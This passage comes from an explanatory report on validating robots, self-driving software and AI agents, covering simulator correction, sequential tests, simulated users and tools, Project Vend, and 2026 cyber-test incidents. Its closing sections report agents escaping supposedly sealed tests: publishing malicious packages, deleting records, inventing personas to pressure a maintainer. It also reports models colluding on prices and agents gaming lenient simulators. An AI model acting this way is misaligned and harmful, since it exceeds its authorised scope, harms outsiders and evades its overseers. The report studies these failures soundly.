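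Software updates cause a different problem. Strictly speaking, each new version starts again at zero miles, because earlier software drove the old ones. If Kalra and Paddock's fleet received an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the version's fatality rate could still be about 150 times the human one. Engineers usually believe that an update made the system safer, and they are usually right, but they base this belief on what they know about the change, not on the number of miles driven without a death. The human benchmark also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

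### SureSim: correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated trials take less time and money than real ones, but their results are biased. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that combines the two. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small number of trusted measurements to correct a large number of machine predictions.

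1. Draw many test cases at random from the situations of interest. A case might be an object and the place where it lies.
2. Build a simulated copy of every case and run the policy in it.
3. Pick n of the cases at random and run them on the real robot as well. These are the paired trials.
4. In each pair, subtract the simulated score f from the real score Y. The average difference is called the rectifier.
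5. Add the rectifier to the average simulated score in the N remaining cases:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials on the real robot and in 15 of the 20 paired simulations. The rectifier is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. If the policy succeeds in 80% of many further simulations, the estimate of its real success rate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, compared with 0.60 from the real trials alone. The estimate is higher because the policy did worse in simulation on the 20 paired cases than on the rest, which suggests that those 20 happened to be slightly harder than usual.

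The estimate is right on average however wrong the simulator is, because the simulated scores are added once and subtracted once, and on average the two cancel. If the simulator reports success every time, the rectifier is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 and the estimate is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, which is exactly the success rate in the real trials. If the simulator's results are coin tosses, the estimate is still right on average but varies more.

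The confidence interval has to hold for any simulator too. Badithela and colleagues compute it with a method that works like a betting game. For each candidate value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the data will come out higher, or lower, than the candidate implies. If the candidate is correct, the odds are fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore discards every candidate against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the remaining candidates form a 95% interval. The method needs to know only the range of the scores, such as 0 to 1. With a bad simulator, the differences between real and simulated scores vary a lot, so the gambler wins slowly and the interval stays wide, but it still contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

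This guarantee assumes that the cases come independently from the same distribution and that the team picks at random which ones get a real trial. If the team instead picks the cases that look interesting, the guarantee no longer applies.

### How good the simulator has to be

A valid interval can still be wider than the one from real trials alone. With very many extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is the variance of Y − f divided by n. Without a simulator it is the variance of Y divided by n. Simulation therefore helps only if

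$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f<\sigma_Y^2\quad\Leftrightarrow\quad\rho>\frac{\sigma_f}{2\,\sigma_Y}$$

where σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, trial by trial. For a success rate s, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)). In the example, that is 0.49 for the real trials and 0.43 for the simulated ones, so ρ must exceed 0.43 / (2 × 0.49) ≈ 0.44.

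The totals of 12 and 15 don't determine ρ. It depends on whether the successes fall on the same cases.

| Cases where both succeed | Correlation ρ | Variance of Y − f | 20 paired trials are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 38 real trials |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 21 real trials |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 15 real trials |
| 9 | 0 | 0.43 | 11 real trials |

The estimate is 0.65 in every row. In the last two, the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

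One remedy is to give the simulated scores a weight between 0 and 1 instead of counting them fully. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a classical technique called control variates. (This is a third Luo.) For k extra simulations, the best weight gives a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

which is never worse than real trials alone. At ρ = 0.24, a great many simulations would cut the variance by about 6%, whereas the unweighted estimate increases it by 36%. But nobody knows the best weight beforehand, and estimating it from a few pairs can make the method trust the simulator too much. When Badithela and colleagues tried this approach on artificial data with a known average, some of its intervals missed the true value too often, especially as the number of simulations grew.

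### Correlation between trials and between policies

The correlations near 0.98 in the previous section compare the average scores of different policies, but SureSim depends on the correlation between real and simulated results across individual trials of a single policy. A simulator could reproduce every policy's success rate perfectly while its failures fell on cases unrelated to the real failures. The correlation across policies would then be 1, but the correlation across trials would be 0, and SureSim would gain nothing from the simulator.

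A simulator whose success rates are all correct is useful only to someone who already knows they are correct, and nobody knows this for a new policy without real trials.

Single trials are hard to predict partly because real trials are random, so the same policy may succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting position. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed in real and simulated trials. They also replaced each simulated run with the average of 20 runs that started from slightly different positions within a two-centimetre square.

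### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored both partial and full success. The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the correlation was about 0.7, and the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed just over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real trials alone would have required. The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned on seven objects. Its correlation was 0.59, and SureSim needed just over 20% fewer real trials.

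Without the hardest of the four starting positions, π0 scored 0.98 on average, the correlation fell to −0.05, and no version of SureSim beat real trials alone. The real scores had a variance of only 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029.

This result is discouraging for safety testing, because a policy that is ready for release should rarely fail. To help, the simulator has to identify the few failures without raising many false alarms. If a policy fails 1% of the time, a video world model with the error rates that Li and colleagues measured would produce false alarms that vary far more than the real results. The unweighted estimate would then need about ten times as many real trials as an estimate made without the model, for the same precision. Paired trials can remove a simulator's bias, but they can't make it better at identifying which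 cases will fail.

The experiments also departed from the rule that every case should come from the same distribution. The paired trials used the team's own objects, while most of the additional simulations used objects from a public library. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. In the four-position test of π0, real trials averaged 0.825, but the published averages imply a SureSim estimate of about 0.78, because the policy did worse in simulation on the library's objects than on the team's. That difference could be due to chance, or the library's objects could be harder, in which case the extra simulations moved the estimate away from the truth.

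*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the need for pairs. The method trains a neural network to predict real results from whatever data a team has, including tests of earlier policy versions, drives in other regions and unrelated simulations. It then corrects the network's predictions with fresh real trials, much as SureSim corrects a simulator. In driving and robot-arm tests, this cut the variance by up to 38.4%. It is a sensible way to use miles driven by an old software version, because they improve the predictions without counting as trials of the new version. The trials used for the correction must still come from the conditions in which the system will be used.

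### Stopping a comparison early

Developers often only want to know which of two policies is better. A standard test fixes the number of trials beforehand. If the result is unclear after 50 trials of each policy, running 20 more and testing again adds another chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. Testing at five evenly spaced points raises a nominal 5% risk of this error to about 14%. Restarting the count after each failure has a similar effect. A robot that fails 10% of the time will eventually produce 30 successes in a row, after about 226 trials on average.

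Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every trial by dividing the allowed risk of error among the checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test designed for robots. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and a total risk of error. With 50 trials per policy and a 5% risk, each step is allotted 0.1 percentage points. A computer works out in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping at each step, so that the test wrongly declares one of two equally good policies better at most 5% of the time.

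One towel-folding experiment compared an early version of a policy with one that had trained eight times as long. Over 50 trials each, they succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. STEP and two older sequential tests would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each policy. Policies with closer success rates need many more trials. For two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, 100 trials each were not enough to decide which was better. If those are the true rates, an ordinary test would need roughly 390 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many published comparisons of robot policies use 10 to 60 trials.

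A later test called N-SCORE, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit. It uses the betting idea again. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it changes to

$$X_{n+1}=X_n\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

where r is a score between 0 and 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The test declares the new policy better once X reaches 20, for a 5% risk. If the new policy scores 0.8 every time, the old one 0.4, and ξ is 0.5, X grows by 20% per round and passes 20 after 17 rounds.

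Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed to reach a decision. On one set of tasks, N-SCORE needed about 70% fewer simulated trials than a fixed plan of 200 per policy, and about 45% fewer real trials than a fixed plan of 50. These savings depend on how many trials the fixed plan allowed. Partial credit also measures something slightly different from task completion, since a policy that usually gets further through a task doesn't necessarily finish it more often. Both tests also assume that trials are independent and conditions don't change. If the gripper wears out during the afternoon, or someone tests the old policy in the morning and the new one after lunch, the stated 5% no longer holds.

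### Searching for rare failures

All of these methods concern averages, and *Sim2Val* stresses that rare, severe outcomes need separate tests. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen.

Importance sampling estimates such a rate by making dangerous conditions common in simulation and then correcting for it. If p(x) is how likely condition x is in real use and q(x) how likely the tester made it, each failure counts p(x)/q(x):

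$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in run } i]$$

Suppose a car has trouble on black ice, which it meets on one trip in 10,000. The tester puts ice into half of 1,000 simulated trips, and the car crashes on 100 of the icy ones. Each crash gets a weight equal to the real frequency of ice divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate of crashes on ice is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 50,000 trips. A thousand ordinary simulated trips would most likely have included no ice.

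The method requires q to cover every way of failing. Suppose the car also crashes on 5% of trips with low sun, which occurs on one trip in 1,000, but the tester's conditions include low sun only once in 100,000 runs. Low sun then causes more than two thirds of all crashes in real use. The 1,000 simulated trips will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will look precise but be far too low. If one such crash turns up, it gets a weight of 100 and pushes the estimated crash rate to about 10%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates of rare harmful outputs from language models can collapse in the same way, even when the altered sampling produces more failures.

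Adversarial search drops the estimate and only looks for failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. 2,000 ordinary runs produced no collisions, but by the formula at the start of this section, the collision rate could still be up to about one in 670 cut-ins.

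They then trained two search methods for 1,000 runs each and tested each on 300 more. The first, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors, caused a collision in about 95% of its runs, but most of these collisions were variations on one pattern and relied on less likely errors. The second, which learns to generate many kinds of dangerous errors, caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and plausible. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of them, and the team attributed the other five to the planner.

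The searches were trying to cause accidents, so neither 95% nor nine in 300 is an accident rate. A search is useful for the individual failures it finds, which engineers can study, fix and replay. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only part of the space of failures, so finding none would prove little. Both truck searches also assumed that position errors follow a bell curve. Warner and colleagues chose this curve as a specification that a real sensor should meet, and did not examine the gap between their simulator and real roads. A sensor that loses sight of the car altogether would fall outside that specification.

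### The cases nobody sampled

Every bound in this section applies only to the distribution of cases it is based on. For clean trials, that distribution is the shirts and rooms the testers happened to use. For SureSim and the sequential tests, it is the set of objects and starting positions they drew from. For importance sampling, it depends on the assumed probability of ice or low sun. More trials reduce uncertainty within that distribution but not outside it.

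Suppose one fold in 1,000 takes place in conditions that no tester sampled, such as a child reaching for the sleeve, and the robot might fail every time. Its overall failure rate could then be 0.1% even if it never fails in any other conditions. No number of failure-free trials, whether 3,000 or 3 million, can bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 0.1% unless the testers start sampling those conditions or the operators keep the robot out of them.

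## How faithful are simulated users and simulated software for testing AI agents?

To test an AI agent that handles returns for a web shop, testers can use a language model to simulate the customers, the order system, or both. A user simulator receives a written role, such as a customer who wants to return an air purifier and has lost the order number, and writes that customer's messages. In a simulated tool environment, when the agent calls a tool to cancel an order, a language model writes the reply that the order system would have sent, and it may also keep track of what changed.

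Simulated users and simulated software cost little, and testers can run them thousands of times, but few people have checked how closely they match real users and software. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), reports that methods for checking whether such an environment is correct are well established, while its fidelity remains under-researched.

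### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

τ-bench is a test in which an agent serves airline and shop customers. The software is real, if small: a database, some tools, and a written policy that the agent must follow. The customer is a language model. At the end of each conversation, an automatic check compares the database with the expected result.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. (This is not the Zhou behind *AgentRobustBench*.) Three separate groups of participants worked through the same 165 tasks. The team also ran 31 language models as customers on those tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference came from the customer.

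The team scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six components and called the average the User-Sim Index:

- Communication style covers things like length, politeness and repetition.
- Information pattern is about how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- Clarification counts questions, doubts and objections.
- Error reaction counts frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- Outcome calibration compares the agent's success rate with simulated and human customers, separately for five levels of task difficulty.
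- Evaluation compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

The first four use simple counts of words and patterns. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7 out of 100. Politeness markers appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 48.

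People scored 92.7 when the team compared each group with the others. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The fifth row shows why the table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much lower-ranked simulator.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 38.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.0 |
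| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 43.6 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.4 |
| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.9 |

About two thirds of the difference between DeepSeek and people comes from style and ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes very differently from a customer, yet the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by about as much as the rates differed between groups of people. So the index is a poor guide for someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds. The outcome component is more useful for that purpose, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

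### How an easy customer inflates the score

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a high of 77.8%.

One pair of conversations suggests why. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. GPT-4o, playing the customer, replies in full sentences, says it doesn't remember the order number, and finishes in three turns. The human participant types just a name and a postcode, gets an authentication error, tries again with a user ID, and later answers "I am not sure" when the agent asks which order it is. That conversation takes eight turns, and each extra turn gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

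In another conversation, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and suggested adding bags to a different booking. A customer who gives way like this lets the agent avoid the hardest part of the job, recovering from its own mistake.

If simulators raised every agent's score by the same amount, testers could subtract it. But the error depends on the agent. Suppose two agents have these success rates:

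| | Customer gives all the details | Customer leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 85% | 40% |
| Agent B | 80% | 65% |

With a simulator that always gives all the details, A succeeds 85% of the time and B 80%. But if 40% of real customers leave something out, A succeeds with 67% of all customers and B with 74%, so the agent with the higher test score is the worse choice. Agents trained with such a simulator are especially likely to resemble A, because they had no practice with customers who leave details out.

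Four of the 31 simulators were models specially trained to imitate users or to write like people. The agent did worse with these four than with people, but that doesn't make them realistic, because Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the models' difficulty following complicated role instructions. Some of them opened the conversation by introducing themselves as customer service staff.

### Better models, but not better customers

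This problem does not reliably shrink as models improve. It shrank within OpenAI's GPT series, where the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's old Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the small, early Claude 3 Haiku.

A likely reason is that developers train these models to be good assistants, which means writing clearly, supplying relevant details and staying polite, and each of these habits is unusual in a customer. The study didn't test this explanation. More recent models may behave differently, although ordinary training doesn't reward a model for forgetting details, such as an order number, as a customer might.

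Prompting the simulated user to be more realistic didn't fix it either. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and get annoyed after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and expressions of emotion became rarer. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the outcome calibration got worse too. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist. Finding it would require human conversations to compare with, and a second set to check that the prompt doesn't merely fit the first.

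Simulators are also lenient in the survey after the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than participants did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the task had succeeded.

Participants often disagreed with the automatic database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and about a third of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can be wrong because they can't see the database and may believe a refund went through when it didn't. The check is also imperfect. It gives the same mark to a completed task and a correct refusal, and later audits found mistakes in some of τ-bench's tasks.

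### The people were playing a role too

The participants were crowd workers paid to act as the customer in each task, so they had no money or travel plans of their own at stake. A real customer who could lose $400 may argue longer, lie about the reason for a return, or give up and phone the bank, but a paid participant has little reason to do any of these.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to identify and remove conversations in which the participant had played the role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the conversations it wrongly rejected were messier than the rest, the remaining ones make the participants look tidier than they were.

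Both problems probably make the measured gap too small, though nobody has shown this. The 92.7 measures how closely paid role-players resemble other paid role-players. The participants were also mostly native English speakers, and all used the same agent. The team repeated the test on five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The simulators' ranking stayed much the same, but the team had no human conversations with that agent.

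Simulated customers can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. These are paired trials like those in the previous section, but with customers instead of shirts.

### When a language model plays the software

Unlike a simulated customer, a simulated software tool can be checked exactly, because researchers can run the real tool's code and compare the results. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) did this with 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. (This is not the Liu who sorted agents' failures into four mismatches.) For each call, they gave a language model the complete current data, the call and the tool's source code, and asked it to predict the tool's reply and every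 change to the stored data. They then ran the code to get the right answer.

The table shows how often seven models predicted the new data exactly. The columns give the number of changes that the call really made.

| Model | None | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% |
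| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% |

Most models did a little better in the last column than in the one before, because some calls with many changes are repetitive. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar makes ten similar changes. Calls that change several different things are harder. In a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, accuracy was 53–81% for one change and 1–6% for five.

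Some mistakes had nothing to do with complexity. DeepSeek rejected a call to mark a task as completed on the grounds that it already was, although the data showed the task as "in progress". In another case, four models rejected valid wildlife sightings for invented reasons, and three of them wrongly treated a latitude of 38.75 degrees as invalid.

The errors that matter most for testing are those in the simulated record that the simulator's reply doesn't reveal. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions on calls with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. For example, the agent reads that the login code has been verified and moves on, while the simulated record still lists the user as unverified. If the agent fails ten steps later because of this, the test will wrongly count it as the agent's error. The simulator can also fail to record damage that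 the agent's call would have done to the real data.

Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference. On calls that changed something, scores ranged from 10% to 23% without the extra reasoning and from 19% to 24.7% with it. The low end rose mostly because DeepSeek improved from 10% to 19%.

### What exact matching hides

These scores are harsh, because one wrong value makes the whole prediction wrong. Verifying the login code changes five values, including the time of verification. Qwen listed all five correctly, except that its time was 34 seconds too late. No model could have known the exact time, which came from the computer's clock when the program ran, and for most purposes a 34-second error wouldn't matter.

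Values of this kind explain part of the collapse shown in the table, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues counted them for six models and found them in 23–28% of the failed predictions with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 got 48 of 250 such calls right, or 19%. If we count every failure that involved such a value as correct, even where the model made other mistakes too, it gets at most 42%.

The reply scores have a similar quirk. On calls that should fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies, mainly because it returned the bare error message without the surrounding data format.

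In other ways the test is easier than real use. It gives the model the correct data for every call, so mistakes don't accumulate. Over a full simulated session, a model that gets each update right 40% of the time, independently, has about a 6% chance of getting three in a row right. The test also gives the model the tool's source code, but anyone who has the code and the data can run the tool instead of simulating it. A simulator is most useful for software one can't run, such as another company's booking system, and there the model also has to guess the rules.

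So for testing, running the real code in an isolated copy is better than simulating it, wherever that code exists. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model specially for the job, which scored 45.3% overall, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models in their standard mode.

### Agents that learned from simulated software

Despite these error rates, agents trained on simulated software do not turn out badly. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Simia, in which a language model starts from a few thousand example conversations and writes tens of thousands of new ones, inventing the customer, the agent's tool calls and the software's replies. A smaller model then learns from them by imitation.

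Simia raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from 36.9% to 58.9% on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-Bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench. GPT-4o scored 54.2% on the same test. The test used real software, so some of what the agent learned from invented replies carried over to real ones. But GPT-4.1 played the customer, so the result shows that the agent got better at serving GPT-4.1, which, by the figures above, isn't the same as getting better at serving people.

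The same team also tried reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's o4-mini simulating the software and judging whether the agent had succeeded. A 7B model (one with about seven billion adjustable numbers) trained this way solved 64.7% of office tasks involving two applications and 34.5% of those involving three. Trained on the real software, it solved 60.8% and 28.6%. These percentages fit test sets of about 50 tasks each, so the advantage amounts to two or three tasks per set. Still, Li, Inan and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the less faithful simulator gave better results. The real software answered a failed action with a short fixed error message, while the simulator explained what was wrong, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break.

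Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, use a simulator in a different sense. Theirs writes new tasks for the agent and, as they point out, doesn't predict state changes or a user's replies. It earns a reward for tasks of the right difficulty:

$$R=e^{-\beta(\hat p-0.5)^2}$$

where p̂ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeded and β sets how fast the reward falls off. Tasks that the agent solves about half the time earn the most. If it always succeeds or always fails, all its attempts look equally good, and it can't learn which actions to prefer.

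A 7B model trained this way rose from 33.0 to 53.6 on average over five benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it rose from 14.2 to 54.5, but on travel planning only from 14.3 to 16.6. Part of the gain comes from ordinary training data, which the original model hadn't seen. A fairer comparison is with a version whose task writer produced new tasks without learning to adjust their difficulty, and GenEnv beat that version by 12.3%. The evaluation also split the household tasks into single steps, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent can complete a whole task.

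### Fit for practice, unfit for the exam

Suppose a simulator judges 20% of all attempts wrongly, at random. An agent whose true success rate is p then appears to succeed at a rate of

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p$$

An agent that improves from 50% to 80% appears to improve only from 50% to 68%. Better behavior still earns more reward on average, though the difference is smaller, so training works but needs more attempts. The same simulator is a poor test because it scores a perfect agent at 80% and, like the video world models described earlier, hides much of the difference between two good agents.

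Systematic simulator errors can also ruin training. If the simulator accepts the agent's claim that a refund has gone through without checking it, the agent can earn its reward just by announcing refunds. This is the same problem as the sunken finger in the cloth simulator. A language model may be even easier to exploit than a physics engine, because it may accept a false message that is fluent and confident.

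Simia and GenEnv got away with faulty simulators partly because their final scores came from somewhere else.

### A simulated shop and a real one

For jobs that last for months, there is one case with both a simulated and a real version. In Vending-Bench, by the safety testing company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business, finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. *Project Vend* (2025) then tried this with a real shop, a small fridge with baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month, and Andon Labs restocked it.

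The shop lost money. When customers asked for metal cubes, the agent quoted prices without doing any research and sold the cubes below cost. Customers also persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and for a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

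The customers were also unusual, because they were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. An office full of AI researchers isn't a typical market, just as paid crowd workers aren't typical airline passengers. Parts of the real shop were staged as well. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

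Anthropic's *Project Vend* update (December 2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent got instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and better tools, such as a customer database and a display of each item's purchase cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

It's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and the customers had begun to tire of haggling. Nobody can rerun the real shop with the customers as they were before, but a simulator allows that kind of rerun.

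The remaining failures were of a kind that few people would think to put in a simulator:

- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. The agent and a second one acting as its boss were ready to sign, until somebody pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, the agent tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard, for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.
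- During a vote on what to name the boss, the agent believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. It then confused naming the boss with choosing one, and announced that the colleague had been elected to the job.

Anthropic concludes that simulations like Vending-Bench "only get you so far". Neither report runs the same model through both the simulated and real versions under matching conditions, so the comparison is loose. But the onion contract still supports the conclusion, because profit in a simulated year can't show whether a model would accept an illegal contract if no simulated customer proposes one.

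According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the second version of the simulation draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, far more than the top models on the leaderboard. The additions reflect only difficulties that have already come up in real deployments, just as fitting a robot simulator to recordings corrects only the errors that show up in them.

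A simulated business can also reveal behavior that an office fridge can't. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor, then broke it before long. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended up with the most money, $11,182.

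The test produced that finding without overcharging any real customers, and the finding counts even if the simulated street was crude, because the models did propose the deals. A year without collusion would have been much weaker evidence that they wouldn't collude in a real market. Failures in a simulator are generally more reliable evidence than successes, at least when the agent's own decisions caused the failure rather than the simulator's errors.

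Even in the second phase of the real shop, the agent had no way to pay for anything online, so a person had to approve each purchase.

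## What has gone wrong when tests of AI agents reached the real world?

The agent in the office shop could lose money and annoy its customers, but it could hardly hurt anyone outside. Tests of hacking skill are riskier. An agent with an open internet connection can attack strangers, but if testers cut the connection, the agent can't fetch the tools a real attacker would use and may score too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used to leave the connection open. According to its *Incident Report*, the aim was to match the conditions of a capable human attacker.

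In 2026, agents acted against real people and companies in both kinds of test. The tests at Anthropic and AISI were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full abilities.

### Tests that were supposed to be sealed

Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). They involved seven test runs, all in environments from Irregular, an outside testing company that Anthropic had named in July. Every prompt included a statement that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were off limits, and three of the four tests had another fault.

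| Agent | Further fault in the set-up | What the agent took the target to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None reported | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package and got into a security firm's live database |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Another contestant's machine in a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
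| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up didn't work | Machines belonging to the exercise | Broke into an outside system and read one person's details |

Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them, so the damage stayed small, mainly by luck. The incidents were also hard to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the Opus 4.6 run. A later scan of 481 million found no further case as severe.

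A sealed test environment can also fail without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from one by using an unknown software flaw. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists that incident, which affected the AI company Hugging Face, along with two others. One was at Meta and involved an outside company's test of the model Muse Spark 1.1. The other was at Google, whose model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

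### A test with the internet switched on

UK AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

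Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible to complete within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts. No monitor watched the runs live, and the activity went on from 25 to 28 July, until a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had made them up.

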